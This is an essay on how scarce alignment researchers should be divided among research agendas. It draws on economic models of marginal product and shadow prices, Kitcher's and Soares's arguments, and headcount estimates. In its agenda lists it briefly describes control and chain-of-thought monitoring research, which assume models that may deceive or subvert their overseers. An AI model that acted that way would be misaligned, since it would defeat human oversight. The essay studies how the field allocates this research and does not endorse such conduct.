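# The opportunity cost of researcher time in AI alignment

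## The argument that weak research bets cost people more than money

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, uses the broader label "AI safety" and defines it as work to keep future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". Nobody has yet shown which methods would achieve this for very capable systems, so researchers spread out over many agendas. An agenda is a line of research with its own theory of how it would help make AI systems safe. Some examples:

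- Interpretability: work out what a neural network is computing internally, so that people could, for instance, detect a model that deceives them.
- Unlearning: strip dangerous knowledge, such as virology, out of a trained model without retraining it from scratch.
- Control: assume that a model is trying to subvert its overseers, and design procedures that still get useful work out of it.

Some people in alignment hold that the main cost of a weak project is the researcher's time, well ahead of the grant money. The opportunity cost of that time is the value of its best alternative use. If a skilled person spends two years on an agenda with poor prospects, the field loses whatever that person would have produced on a better one.

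Suppose a funder is paying three researchers to work on an agenda she has come to doubt. She can renew their grants for two years, or she can let them lapse, and the researchers will move to other work. The salaries are easy to count. FAR.AI, a non-profit alignment institute with offices in Berkeley, advertises a *Research Scientist* job at $120,000 to $190,000 a year. At those rates, three people would cost between $720,000 and $1.14 million over two years, before equipment, travel and computing.

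Pay may be a poor guide to what the three are worth to the field, though. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd, who co-founded the careers-advice charity, recalls biomedical researchers saying that the best scientists often produce far more than the rest. He adds that labs in effect pay them about the same, so an additional top scientist is worth much more to a lab than their salary. This is testimony from another science, not a measurement, but it explains why counting salaries might miss most of the loss.

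The opportunity cost of renewing the grants depends on what the three researchers would otherwise do with those two years. They might join a stronger agenda, continue the same work with other funding, take jobs building commercial AI products, or spend the first year learning a new subfield.

### Margins and shortages

Agendas should be compared by how much one more researcher would add to each, not by how good the existing work is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people on agenda A produce 40 useful results a year, and an eleventh would raise the total to 41. Four people on agenda B produce 8, and a fifth would raise the total to 11. Agenda A has the higher average product, at four results per person against two. But a new researcher should go to B because its marginal product, the extra output from adding one more person, is three results against one for A.

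An agenda is a weak bet when people judge that one more researcher would add less to it than to another available agenda. By this definition, A is a weak bet even though its researchers have the better record. That justifies moving one or two people from A to B, but not shutting A down, which would lose all 40 results, including those from its first and most productive members.

An organisation is talent-constrained when it cannot hire more suitable people at the going pay, even though it has the money, and funding-constrained when it can find suitable people but cannot pay them. EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* gives the example of two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which just covers its current costs, and cannot afford the good candidates who write to it.

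EA Forum notes that Vipul Naik suggested in 2014 that the richer organisation might simply pay too little, while allowing for considerations on the other side. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* gives one of them. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, it may have to raise everyone's pay to be fair, and the eleventh person then costs about twice the old salary. Even a large raise may attract few candidates if they care mostly about things other than money.

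80,000 Hours has also used a different definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if people who could take an important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning money elsewhere and donating it. That test depends on how much the candidates could earn, so an organisation that lacks a community organiser looks more talent-constrained than one that lacks an operations chief, merely because operations chiefs can earn high salaries elsewhere. The definition based on the going pay doesn't have this problem.

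The same article adds that an organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither, for example when management time limits it. It also argues that fields lack particular skills rather than talent in general. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of the published evidence on hiring, describes a steady flow of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could mentor them. Whether the funder's three researchers are scarce therefore depends on their skills and seniority.

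### The four premises

Written out, the argument that weak bets cost people more than money has four premises:

1. Suitable researchers are scarcer than money.
2. Agendas differ greatly in value at the margin, and people can tell which are stronger.
3. Researchers on a weak agenda would move to a stronger one if the weak one closed.
4. They would still be productive there.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises, as we can see using the invented numbers above. Suppose the three researchers each produce one result a year on their current agenda and would each produce three on the stronger one. Over two years, they would produce 6 results if their grants were renewed and 18 if they switched, so the field would get 12 fewer results from renewing the grants.

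If researchers are instead plentiful and money is scarce, good applicants are already waiting for posts on the stronger agenda. The funder can hire three of them with the salaries she saves by dropping the weak bet. The stronger agenda then produces the 18 results whether or not the original three researchers move to it, so the main cost of the weak bet was the roughly one million dollars spent on it.

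If instead researchers are scarce but the funder has ranked the agendas in the wrong order, moving the three researchers loses 12 results.

The gain from closing the grants shrinks if some researchers don't move to the stronger agenda or are less productive there. If each researcher has only an even chance of joining it, and otherwise leaves the field, the expected 18 results fall to 9. If those who move also keep only 60% of their productivity, the figure falls to 5.4, which is less than the 6 they produce by staying put. With these numbers, closing the grants helps only if the chance of moving, multiplied by the share of productivity retained, is above one third. That threshold is the weaker agenda's marginal product divided by the stronger one's, so the larger the gap between agendas, the more lost researchers and lost productivity can be tolerated. A proper economic model would also let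 marginal products fall as more people join the stronger agenda.

Different evidence bears on each premise. The evidence on scarcity includes headcounts, budgets, vacancies, rejections, pay and employers' reports. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a selective training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviews suggested that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is funding for more. Experiments with AI research agents are also relevant, because a funder who can buy research labour as computing time depends less on scarce people.

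The most disputed part of the argument is probably how to rank research agendas. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that interpretability was a poor way to reduce the risks from AI, that almost anything it might be used for is easier to do without it, and that its opportunity costs "can be huge", especially for researchers at big AI companies. His alternatives included technical work in support of regulation, adversarial training (training a model against inputs designed to make it fail) and public outreach. He also wrote that he had leaned towards overstating his claims to start a discussion, and that some researchers should keep working on interpretability because everyone is so uncertain.

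A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that Charbel-Raphaël had listed the alternatives without arguing that they were valuable. The objection is fair and applies to any claim about opportunity cost, because showing that an agenda is bad doesn't establish a loss unless someone also makes the case for a better one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Charbel-Raphaël that he was reasoning about novel science in the wrong way, since big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. If Ngo is right, estimates of marginal product are least reliable for the most exploratory agendas. But his point counts against confident rankings in general, including any that favour interpretability.

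Informed people have continued to disagree since. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading interpretability method. The next month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for more focus on interpretability, as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, since DeepMind's team was judging one method and Amodei was writing about the whole project of understanding models from the inside. But a funder deciding that spring whether to move three people off interpretability would have got little help from the experts. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, on a Stanford site, accepts that current methods may fail and treats this as a reason to look for better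 ones. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay of December 2024, makes a much broader criticism, that most AI safety researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because they are plausible bottlenecks. Someone persuaded by that essay would see weak bets nearly everywhere, and would probably not send people to the agendas on Charbel-Raphaël's list.

Evidence on whether researchers would move comes from the histories of agendas that closed and from studies of other sciences. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to grants for particular topics, and found that shifting someone's work even slightly takes a lot of money. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the shifts that the grants produced faded after four to five years.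 Alignment researchers may be more mobile than established biomedical scientists, but there are hints that they are also reluctant to change topics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on" (quoted in Arb Research's entry on the company).

Evidence on productivity after a move is harder to find, because it requires comparing one person's output on two agendas. Research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance, should transfer well because it is not tied to one method. MATS Research describes it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Familiarity with a particular agenda's tools and open problems is worth less elsewhere. Myers, however, estimates that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, perhaps enough to more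 than offset the extra cost of redirecting them.

### Three decisions

People use the argument to settle at least three kinds of decision, and the premises carry different weight in each.

A funder closing a grant depends on all four. She can stop paying the researchers but cannot tell them where to go next, so she bears the full risk that they leave the field or find another backer for the same work. She also has little time to find out what they would do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of grantmakers working on AI safety at 30 to 60 worldwide, and reports that their teams are too stretched to take up every promising opportunity. Adding experienced people to those teams would also take them away from other valuable work. A grantmaker interviewed for the overview said that the opportunity cost of moving an impactful senior person into grantmaking is "usually huge". That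 person had become a grantmaker early in their own career, so they were partly defending their own choice.

An organisation reassigning its own staff is in an easier position. It pays the same salaries whichever project people work on, so it only has to compare the uses of their time. It can also offer the next project before ending the last one, which makes a move much more likely, though Altman's remark suggests that even an employer's influence has limits. In its advertisement for a *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI contrasts itself with labs that bet on a single research direction, saying that it makes initial investigations in several areas and scales up only the most promising. Its researchers can therefore move to other work when a project disappoints, whereas a lab with one agenda may have to close if it abandons that agenda.

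Newcomers choosing a first topic have the least to lose by switching, because they have no expertise to leave behind. Doubts about whether researchers would move and stay productive mostly don't apply to them, but they may not be able to tell a strong agenda from a weak one. Many seem to follow the crowd. In June 2023, according to Charbel-Raphaël, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were on interpretability. He admitted that he had steered too many of his own students toward it. He also granted that interpretability is very good at drawing new technical people into the field. Some of them might otherwise never have come, and a count of research output would miss that benefit.

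But the argument relies on researcher time being scarce, and this premise is weakest for newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. The senior researchers who supervise them have scarce time. A large part of the opportunity cost of a newcomer's choice is therefore the mentor's time, which could have gone to a different student or to the mentor's own research.

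## What economic theory says about allocating scarce researchers

Economists would treat the funder's choice as a problem of allocating limited resources. Suppose a planner can employ at most N researchers, each at a salary of w, and spend at most B dollars. She wants to divide the researchers among several agendas so that total output is as large as possible.

Lagrange's method, the usual way to solve such problems, subtracts from total output a charge λ (lambda) for every person she uses and a charge μ (mu) for every dollar she spends. At the best division, adding one more person to any agenda in use brings no net gain after those charges:

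marginal product of each agenda in use = λ + wμ

The two charges are shadow prices. The shadow price of headcount, λ, is how much total output would rise if one more researcher became available and the budget stayed the same. The shadow price of money, μ, is the rise from one more dollar. A researcher on a weak project takes up one position and w dollars, so the field loses λ + wμ in output, minus whatever they add there.

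If the budget doesn't bind, μ is zero and the opportunity cost is only the person's time, however large the salary. If suitable applicants are waiting for jobs, λ is zero and the weak bet costs only money.

Saying that the budget doesn't bind is a strong claim, because money also buys computing, and μ is above zero as long as more computing would help some agenda. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another $1 million of computing would add half a result a year, that λ is one result a year, and that the salary w is $300,000. Employing the researcher for a year then forgoes 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 results, and salary accounts for 13% of that. If the same $1 million would add five results, the total is 2.5 results and salary accounts for 60%. The argument that weak bets lose more in researchers' time than in money therefore requires λ to be larger than wμ, which depends on how researchers compare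 with the other things money can buy.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model how a limited number of researchers divide themselves among open problems. In their model, if every problem had an owner who hired researchers to work on it, λ would be the rent that owners paid for each researcher. Nobody owns an alignment agenda, so nobody pays this rent and it doesn't appear in grant budgets.

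### How many people should leave a weak agenda

Suppose an agenda with n researchers produces a√n results, so quadrupling the staff doubles the output. The strong agenda has a = 3, the weak one has a = 1, and there are 100 researchers to divide between them.

| Strong / weak | Strong agenda | Weak agenda | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 / 30 | 25.1 | 5.5 | 30.6 |
| 90 / 10 | 28.5 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
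| 100 / 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |

Suppose an agenda with n researchers produces a√n results, where a is 3 for the strong agenda and 1 for the weak one. One more researcher then adds about a/(2√n) results. With 70 people on the strong agenda and 30 on the weak one, that is 0.179 on the strong agenda and 0.091 on the weak one, so moving people to the strong agenda raises total output. At 90/10 it is 0.158 on both, which is the shadow price of headcount, and moving more people would lower output. Going from 70/30 to 90/10 raises total output by about 3%. Closing the weak agenda would reduce output to below its level at 70/30, because the last ten people produce 3.2 results there and would add only 1.5 on the strong agenda.

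So far the movers lose nothing by moving. If they keep only part of their productivity, the first move from 70/30 pays only when that share is above 0.091/0.179, or about 0.51. The threshold climbs as more people move, since the two marginal products draw together, and the best number of movers falls quickly:

| Retained productivity | Best number to move | Total after that move | Total if all 30 move |
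| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20 | 31.6 | 30.0 |
| 80% | 16 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| 60% | 7 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 30.6 | 27.7 |

At 60%, moving the best number of people raises output by only 0.06 results, which is far too small to be worth the disruption. A planner may therefore gain almost nothing by shrinking an agenda, even if it is a weak bet by the definition used here.

The answer changes if returns are constant, so that each person on the strong agenda adds 3 results and each person on the weak one adds 1, however many colleagues they have. Then a 70/30 split yields 240 results, 90/10 yields 280 and 100/0 yields 300. Closing the weak agenda is right as long as movers keep more than a third of their productivity, the same threshold as in the case of the three researchers, which also assumed constant returns.

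Real agendas probably fall between these cases. If output grew with the 0.75 power of headcount instead of the square root, the best split would be about 99 to 1. With the 0.25 power, it would be about 81 to 19. Two people who agree about the quality of a weak agenda may therefore disagree about whether to close it or shrink it because they disagree about how fast returns fall. There seem to be no published estimates of that rate for any alignment agenda.

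The planner may also have the ranking wrong. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the agenda she calls strong is really the weak one, and that she won't find out in time to react. The expected values of a are then 2.5 and 1.5, and the best split is about 74 to 26. Her original 70/30 split produces within 0.1% of the maximum output. When returns fall this fast, even modest doubt about the ranking removes the case for moving people.

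### What one more researcher costs to hire

The planner had a fixed number of researchers, N, but higher pay attracts some people. The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in available researchers when pay rises by one percent.

Take an employer with 100 researchers on $300,000 each who wants one more. With e = 1, adding 1% to the staff takes a 1% raise. If everyone has to get it, the raise costs $3,000 for each of the 100 existing staff, or $300,000, on top of the newcomer's own $300,000. With e = 0.2, the same hire takes a 5% raise, which costs $1.5 million for the existing staff, and the total comes to $1.8 million. In general, one more person costs

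w(1 + 1/e)

In the 80,000 Hours example from the previous section, e = 1, so an eleventh employee costs about twice the old salary. At e = 5 the hire would cost $360,000, only a little more than the salary. A strict limit on headcount is the extreme case, where e = 0 and no amount of money brings in another person.

Talent scarcity is therefore a matter of degree. The extra w/e is a cost on top of salary, and it plays the same role as λ in the planner's problem. If e is 0.2, replacing the funder's three researchers would cost $5.4 million a year, against $900,000 in salaries. The claim that the main loss from weak bets is researcher time would be right in that case, but wrong if e is 5.

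A few qualifications matter for alignment:

- The formula applies when the employer must raise everyone's pay. One that can quietly offer more to a single candidate pays only that person's price.
- The raise goes to the existing staff. It is a loss to the field only if the employer would otherwise have spent the money on something useful.
- A single employer can face a much higher elasticity than the whole field, because it can hire from its neighbours. That solves its own shortage and leaves the field with the same number of people.

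*The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) borrows a distinction between two meanings of "shortage" from the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron. Economists mean that the number of scientists responds slowly when demand for them rises, while policymakers often mean that society undervalues what scientists could contribute. The usual explanation for the slow response is long training, which suggests that the supply elasticity e is lower over two years than over ten. Economists disagree about how low it is in other sciences.

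Myers also points out that the elasticity matters less if most discoveries come from people who would have become scientists anyway. Policymakers should then worry less about enlarging the workforce and more about which projects it pursues. If the same is true in alignment, where most people take a pay cut to do the work, there is more reason to care about researchers working on unpromising projects. But Myers reports that some sociologists expect the big advances to come from outsiders, and he considers the evidence on both sides largely anecdotal.

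### Dividing people among rival approaches

The square-root example adds the outputs of two agendas. Often, though, researchers are trying different routes to the same answer, and the planner cares about the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Philosophers of science have worked on this case since *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), which describes chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. Each chemist therefore rationally chooses it, and the community fails because only model building would have succeeded.

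Kitcher gives each method a return function, the probability that it delivers an answer when n people work on it. In his simplest version this is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with the supply elasticity. The number p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how fast it responds to extra people. Assuming that at most one method can succeed, he finds that the best number to put on the better method is

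n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The community should divide its researchers between the two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Suppose that crystallography has a 60% chance of success with unlimited effort, model building has a 20% chance, and there are 100 chemists. If k is 0.05, the best split is 61 to 39, which gives a 74% chance of an answer, compared with 60% if everyone uses crystallography. If k is 0.01, everyone should use crystallography. Crystallography is three times as promising in both cases, but its hundredth worker adds much more to the chance of success when k is 0.01.

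The best allocation can change if a method produces little until it has a critical mass of people, then improves rapidly, then levels off. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve. Suppose each method needs all 100 chemists to reach its full chance of success, which is again 60% for one and 20% for the other. A 70/30 split then gives a 51% chance of success, 90/10 gives 59% and 100/0 gives 60%. Closing the weaker approach is better than cutting it to ten people, because ten are too few to make much progress. If alignment agendas work like this, a planner who cuts every doubtful agenda to a few people would be making a mistake.

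Kitcher then asks what happens when the chemists care only about winning a prize. Each chemist's chance of winning is their method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so some will leave a crowded method for a worse one with fewer rivals. With k at 0.05, they settle at a split of about 85 to 15, and the chance of an answer is 70%. This is better than the 60% that the high-minded chemists achieve, but below the optimum. He also notes that a large community can get stuck on one method when the alternative needs a critical mass, because no one gains by switching alone. A laboratory head can solve this by moving a whole group at once, and a funder can do so by offering several people places on a new agenda together.

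Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, built on this work to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that the rule spreads scientists efficiently among research programmes when a second success adds little to the first. If he is right, a field with healthy incentives might need little central reallocation. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, reply that credit comes from individual scientists rather than a central body. These scientists credit whoever they believe was first, and they are more likely to have heard of well-connected colleagues. In Rubin and Schneider's model, this can disadvantage minority groups and push the division of labour away from the optimum. Alignment is a small field in which many people know one another, so personal connections may matter a good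 deal.

These models also assume that people know the return functions. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, drop that assumption and simulate scientists exploring an unknown landscape. Each location is a research approach, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Scientists who followed others' discoveries did worse than scientists who worked independently. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had already taken, did far better than either. Adding some mavericks also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon think Kitcher's and Strevens's approach fits races to a single answer, such as the structure of DNA, but that most science consists of related projects that build on one another. Much alignment work looks more like these related projects, although the simulation leaves out the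 disadvantages mavericks may face from lacking mentors or colleagues.

Another reason to keep approaches diverse is that teams using the same approach may fail together. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that society should usually run parallel projects on any problem worth pursuing, because research outcomes are uncertain. The exception is where increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversifying, which is the critical-mass point again. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of working, and two teams using it would succeed or fail together, so the second team adds nothing. Moving that team to an unrelated approach with only a 10% chance would raise the overall chance of success from 30% to 37%. The second team should therefore take the approach with the lower odds.

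Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competitors choose projects that are too similar. It makes no difference to society who solves a problem, but each researcher wants to be the one who does, and values a success less if a rival also succeeds.

### Why researchers crowd into popular areas

If researchers sort themselves well, as they do in the square-root example, a funder need not worry much about who works on what. Suppose people on each agenda share its results equally, and everyone joins whichever agenda offers the larger share. They end up split 90/10, which is also the best split, and each person's share is 0.316 results on either agenda.

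Researchers go where the average return is highest, while a planner would send them where the marginal return is highest. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that the two allocations match only if output is a constant times some power of headcount, such as its square root. When output is the probability of solving a problem, no power function can hold at every scale, because a probability can't exceed one. Each new entrant to a crowded area then gains mostly at the expense of the people already there. In the standard models of races to innovate, too many researchers work on the "hot" problems with the highest expected returns, and too few on the rest.

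The bias is worse when researchers can work on the remaining problems later. In one of their examples, two researchers face two problems, worth 3 and 1. A person working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two people working together solve it with probability 1/2. Over a single period, the expected value is 1.5 whether they both take the valuable problem or split up. If there is a second period, splitting up in the first gives 2.55 and working together on the valuable problem gives 2.50, because they can still solve the valuable problem in the second period if they fail in the first. But a researcher whose colleague is on the valuable problem expects 1.25 from joining and about 0.90 from taking the other one, so both work on the valuable problem.

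The difference in that example is small, but it can be large when researchers keep moving from solved problems to new ones and each move is costly. In a rough calculation based on estimates of the value of patents, with a switching cost of $1 million, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that self-directed researchers achieve only about 28% of the best attainable value. The figure falls to about 17% as the switching cost approaches zero. In a version with no switching and a different distribution of values, the optimum is at most about 20% better than what self-directed researchers achieve.

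These percentages should not be carried over to alignment, because the model assumes that researchers compete for prizes and that new problems arrive at the same rate whatever anyone works on. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that solving good problems may open up others, which would weaken the result. The direction of the bias is more likely to carry over, since alignment researchers also compete for credit and jobs.

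Crowding can both weaken and support the argument about weak bets. The strongest agenda may already have so many people that one more adds less than its reputation suggests, and adding a researcher to a popular agenda can itself be the weak bet. The complaint that 14 of 16 ARENA projects were on interpretability is better read as a concern about crowding than as a claim that interpretability is worthless. Crowding also means that a planner can't treat the flow of researchers into an agenda as evidence that more people should join.

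### Keeping a few people on, and work that can't be hurried

Even when constant returns favor closing the weaker agenda, a planner might keep a small group on it in case the ranking changes. Economists call the worth of such a reserve its option value. In the earlier example, where the two agendas yield 3 and 1 results per person a year, leaving five people on the weaker one for two years forgoes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a discovery then raises the weaker agenda's yield to 6 per person, at which point all 100 researchers should switch and would produce 300 more results a year. If having five experts in place lets the field switch a year sooner, the option is worth 10% of 300, or 30 results, and the planner should keep them there. The break-even chance is just under 7%. If only 20 people could usefully switch, however, the option would be worth 6 results,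 and the planner should move the five to the stronger agenda.

Option value can justify keeping a few researchers on a doubtful agenda, but seldom a large team. The argument also requires that closing the agenda would destroy something slow to rebuild. If the agenda's methods are well documented and its former researchers are still in the field, most of the option to resume it remains even when no one is working on it.

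Kitcher gives historical examples of scientists who kept working on unpopular theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for it. He also thinks it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley and a few others went on defending phlogiston, a substance that chemists had once believed was released by burning materials. Continental drift was later accepted and phlogiston wasn't, but nobody at the time could have been sure which theory would succeed.

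The models described so far treat ten people working for one year as equivalent to one person working for ten. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, disputes this for alignment. In his toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if that research completes all 900 parallel person-years.

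Soares was arguing against research that speeds up AI, and he offered the numbers as an illustration. But the distinction between serial and parallel work also matters for moving people. He considers work close to observing the behaviour of current systems more parallel, since many people can make the observations at once. He considers work that needs new concepts, such as a theory of how minds and optimisation operate, more serial. His evidence is his own reading of the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks fields have often needed a new generation to find better ideas. This evidence is suggestive at most, and others may read the history differently.

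If Soares is right, a researcher's marginal product on serial work has little to do with headcount formulas. In the toy model, a fifth person on the four long pieces adds nothing, so the field loses nothing by moving that person elsewhere. Removing one of the other four could delay the whole solution by years, and a replacement might have to start from the beginning. Hiring more people for the parallel work wouldn't make up for the delay. Soares doesn't want everyone on the theoretical work, because he is too pessimistic about it, but he thinks it deserves far more effort than it gets.

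The date of AGI then matters more than the number of researchers. If AGI is 40 years away, the field has time to interrupt a 25-year piece of work and restart it, but not if AGI is 26 years away. If it is 24 years away, the work can't be finished however researchers are allocated, and one extra year before AGI would help more than any number of new recruits.

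## Headcounts and budgets: how many people work on what, and with how much money

The planner in these models knows how many researchers she has and how much she can spend, but anyone allocating real researchers has to estimate both, and the published estimates are rough.

### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) is probably the fullest headcount. He listed the organisations he knew of, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made an "intuitive guess" at its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job. He estimated 604 FTEs in 67 technical organisations and about 500 more in governance, policy and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100 respectively.

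McAleese's figures for the big AI companies look low. He gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. When a commenter questioned this, he explained that he counts teams working full-time on technical safety, and may miss many staff who work on it some of the time. Another commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Arb Research's catalogue, from a few months later, lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, so a total of 40 people would mean about three per team. McAleese might leave out some of those teams, such as Trust and Safety, but probably not most of them.

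One commenter guessed that the true total was 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs, because McAleese keeps raising his estimates for past years. In 2022, McAleese thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he thought there had been more than 100. If he keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, he is presumably missing similar people now.

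McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time, which fits the commenter's explanation. But he had also changed his method. The old version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one assumes that each has always had its current number of staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind as far back as 2010. Part of the upward revision comes from that assumption, so the revisions justify a smaller correction than the commenter suggested.

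The same assumption distorts the growth rate. McAleese finds that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, but actual growth was probably faster because the inflated early figures make the curve too flat. Going from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 implies 26% a year, which is probably too high because the new list includes organisations that the old one missed. Arb Research's *Methodology* page puts growth at around 20%.

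Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. In May 2026, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's totals to about 1,400 technical and non-technical FTEs in a comment on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, replied that 1,400 was probably an underestimate because McAleese had missed company staff and academics.

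### How many work on each agenda

McAleese assigns each organisation to a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs therefore count as interpretability, although the company also works on control, evaluations and much else. Arb Research estimates the number of people on each agenda instead:

| Agenda | What people do | Estimated FTEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment | Improve a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs in training | Over 500 "in some sense" |
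| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithms a network has learned | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what a model is able to do | 100+ |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers | 5–50 |
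| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how a system forms concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers humans and AI | 3 |

These numbers are very rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they specialise in almost none of the agendas. The top of their range for control is ten times the bottom. They presumably wrote "in some sense" for iterative alignment because company teams do this work largely to make better products. They give no estimate for agent foundations, the attempt to give ideas such as agency and optimisation a mathematical basis.

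The entries also overlap, so adding them up counts some people more than once. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" each have 30 to 60 FTEs, and the same ten people are named under both. One of them is Dario Amodei, who also runs Anthropic. The 14 entries that Arb Research files under interpretability add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs, while the organisations in McAleese's interpretability category have 122. The true number is probably between the two estimates, since McAleese leaves out people who do interpretability at organisations he puts in other categories.

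The catalogue also contained some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the companies listed, found that the company's entry cited its work under invented titles, apparently written by a language model. Arb Research has since corrected the entry. The mistake didn't involve headcounts, but it is a reason to treat any single entry with caution.

Arb Research also says it mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about. It has therefore probably missed some people doing early-stage conceptual work, most of whom would belong in the bottom rows of the table.

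### How many people are on weak bets

The number of people an opportunity-cost argument applies to depends on which agendas the person making it thinks are weak.

Suppose a funder thinks the small theoretical agendas are the weak ones. Arb Research gives estimates for eight of these, including natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda and some formal work on corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Together they have 14 to 73 FTEs, or fewer if some people were counted twice. If all of these people moved to other agendas, the rest of McAleese's technical field would grow by 2% to 14%. If output rises with the square root of headcount, as in the earlier example, the rest of the field would produce 1% to 7% more, but whatever the theorists would have found would be lost. Restarting their work later could also be slow, because some of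 it is the conceptual work that Nate Soares thinks is hard to hurry.

At least 122 people work on interpretability, a fifth of McAleese's technical total. Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that interpretability is the weak bet.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth claims that the "large majority" of the field mostly picks problems because they are easy. That covers far more people, about 480 of McAleese's 604 if "large majority" means 80%.

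Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether his progress matters.

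An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy topics, and each year 30% of those on hard topics stay, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. After two years, about 5 people remain on the hard topics and 32 on the easy ones. Nearly nine in ten of those who remain work on easy topics, even though the newcomers had no preference for them.

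Wentworth adds that some newcomers drop hard problems almost immediately. They cannot see how to start, turn to something easier and find a justification afterwards. He suspects a similar process at AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety allows racing. Wentworth apologises for these guesses about other people's motives.

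One reply is that whether a problem is worth working on depends partly on whether a researcher can make progress on it. If Alice can't make progress on her problem, the field loses almost nothing when she leaves it. Bob's results may be modest, but they could still be more valuable than another failed attempt at Alice's problem. Arb Research's summary of the thinking behind iterative alignment includes the assumption that dangerous capabilities will be harder to achieve than alignment. If that is right, the easy work may be most of what the field needs.

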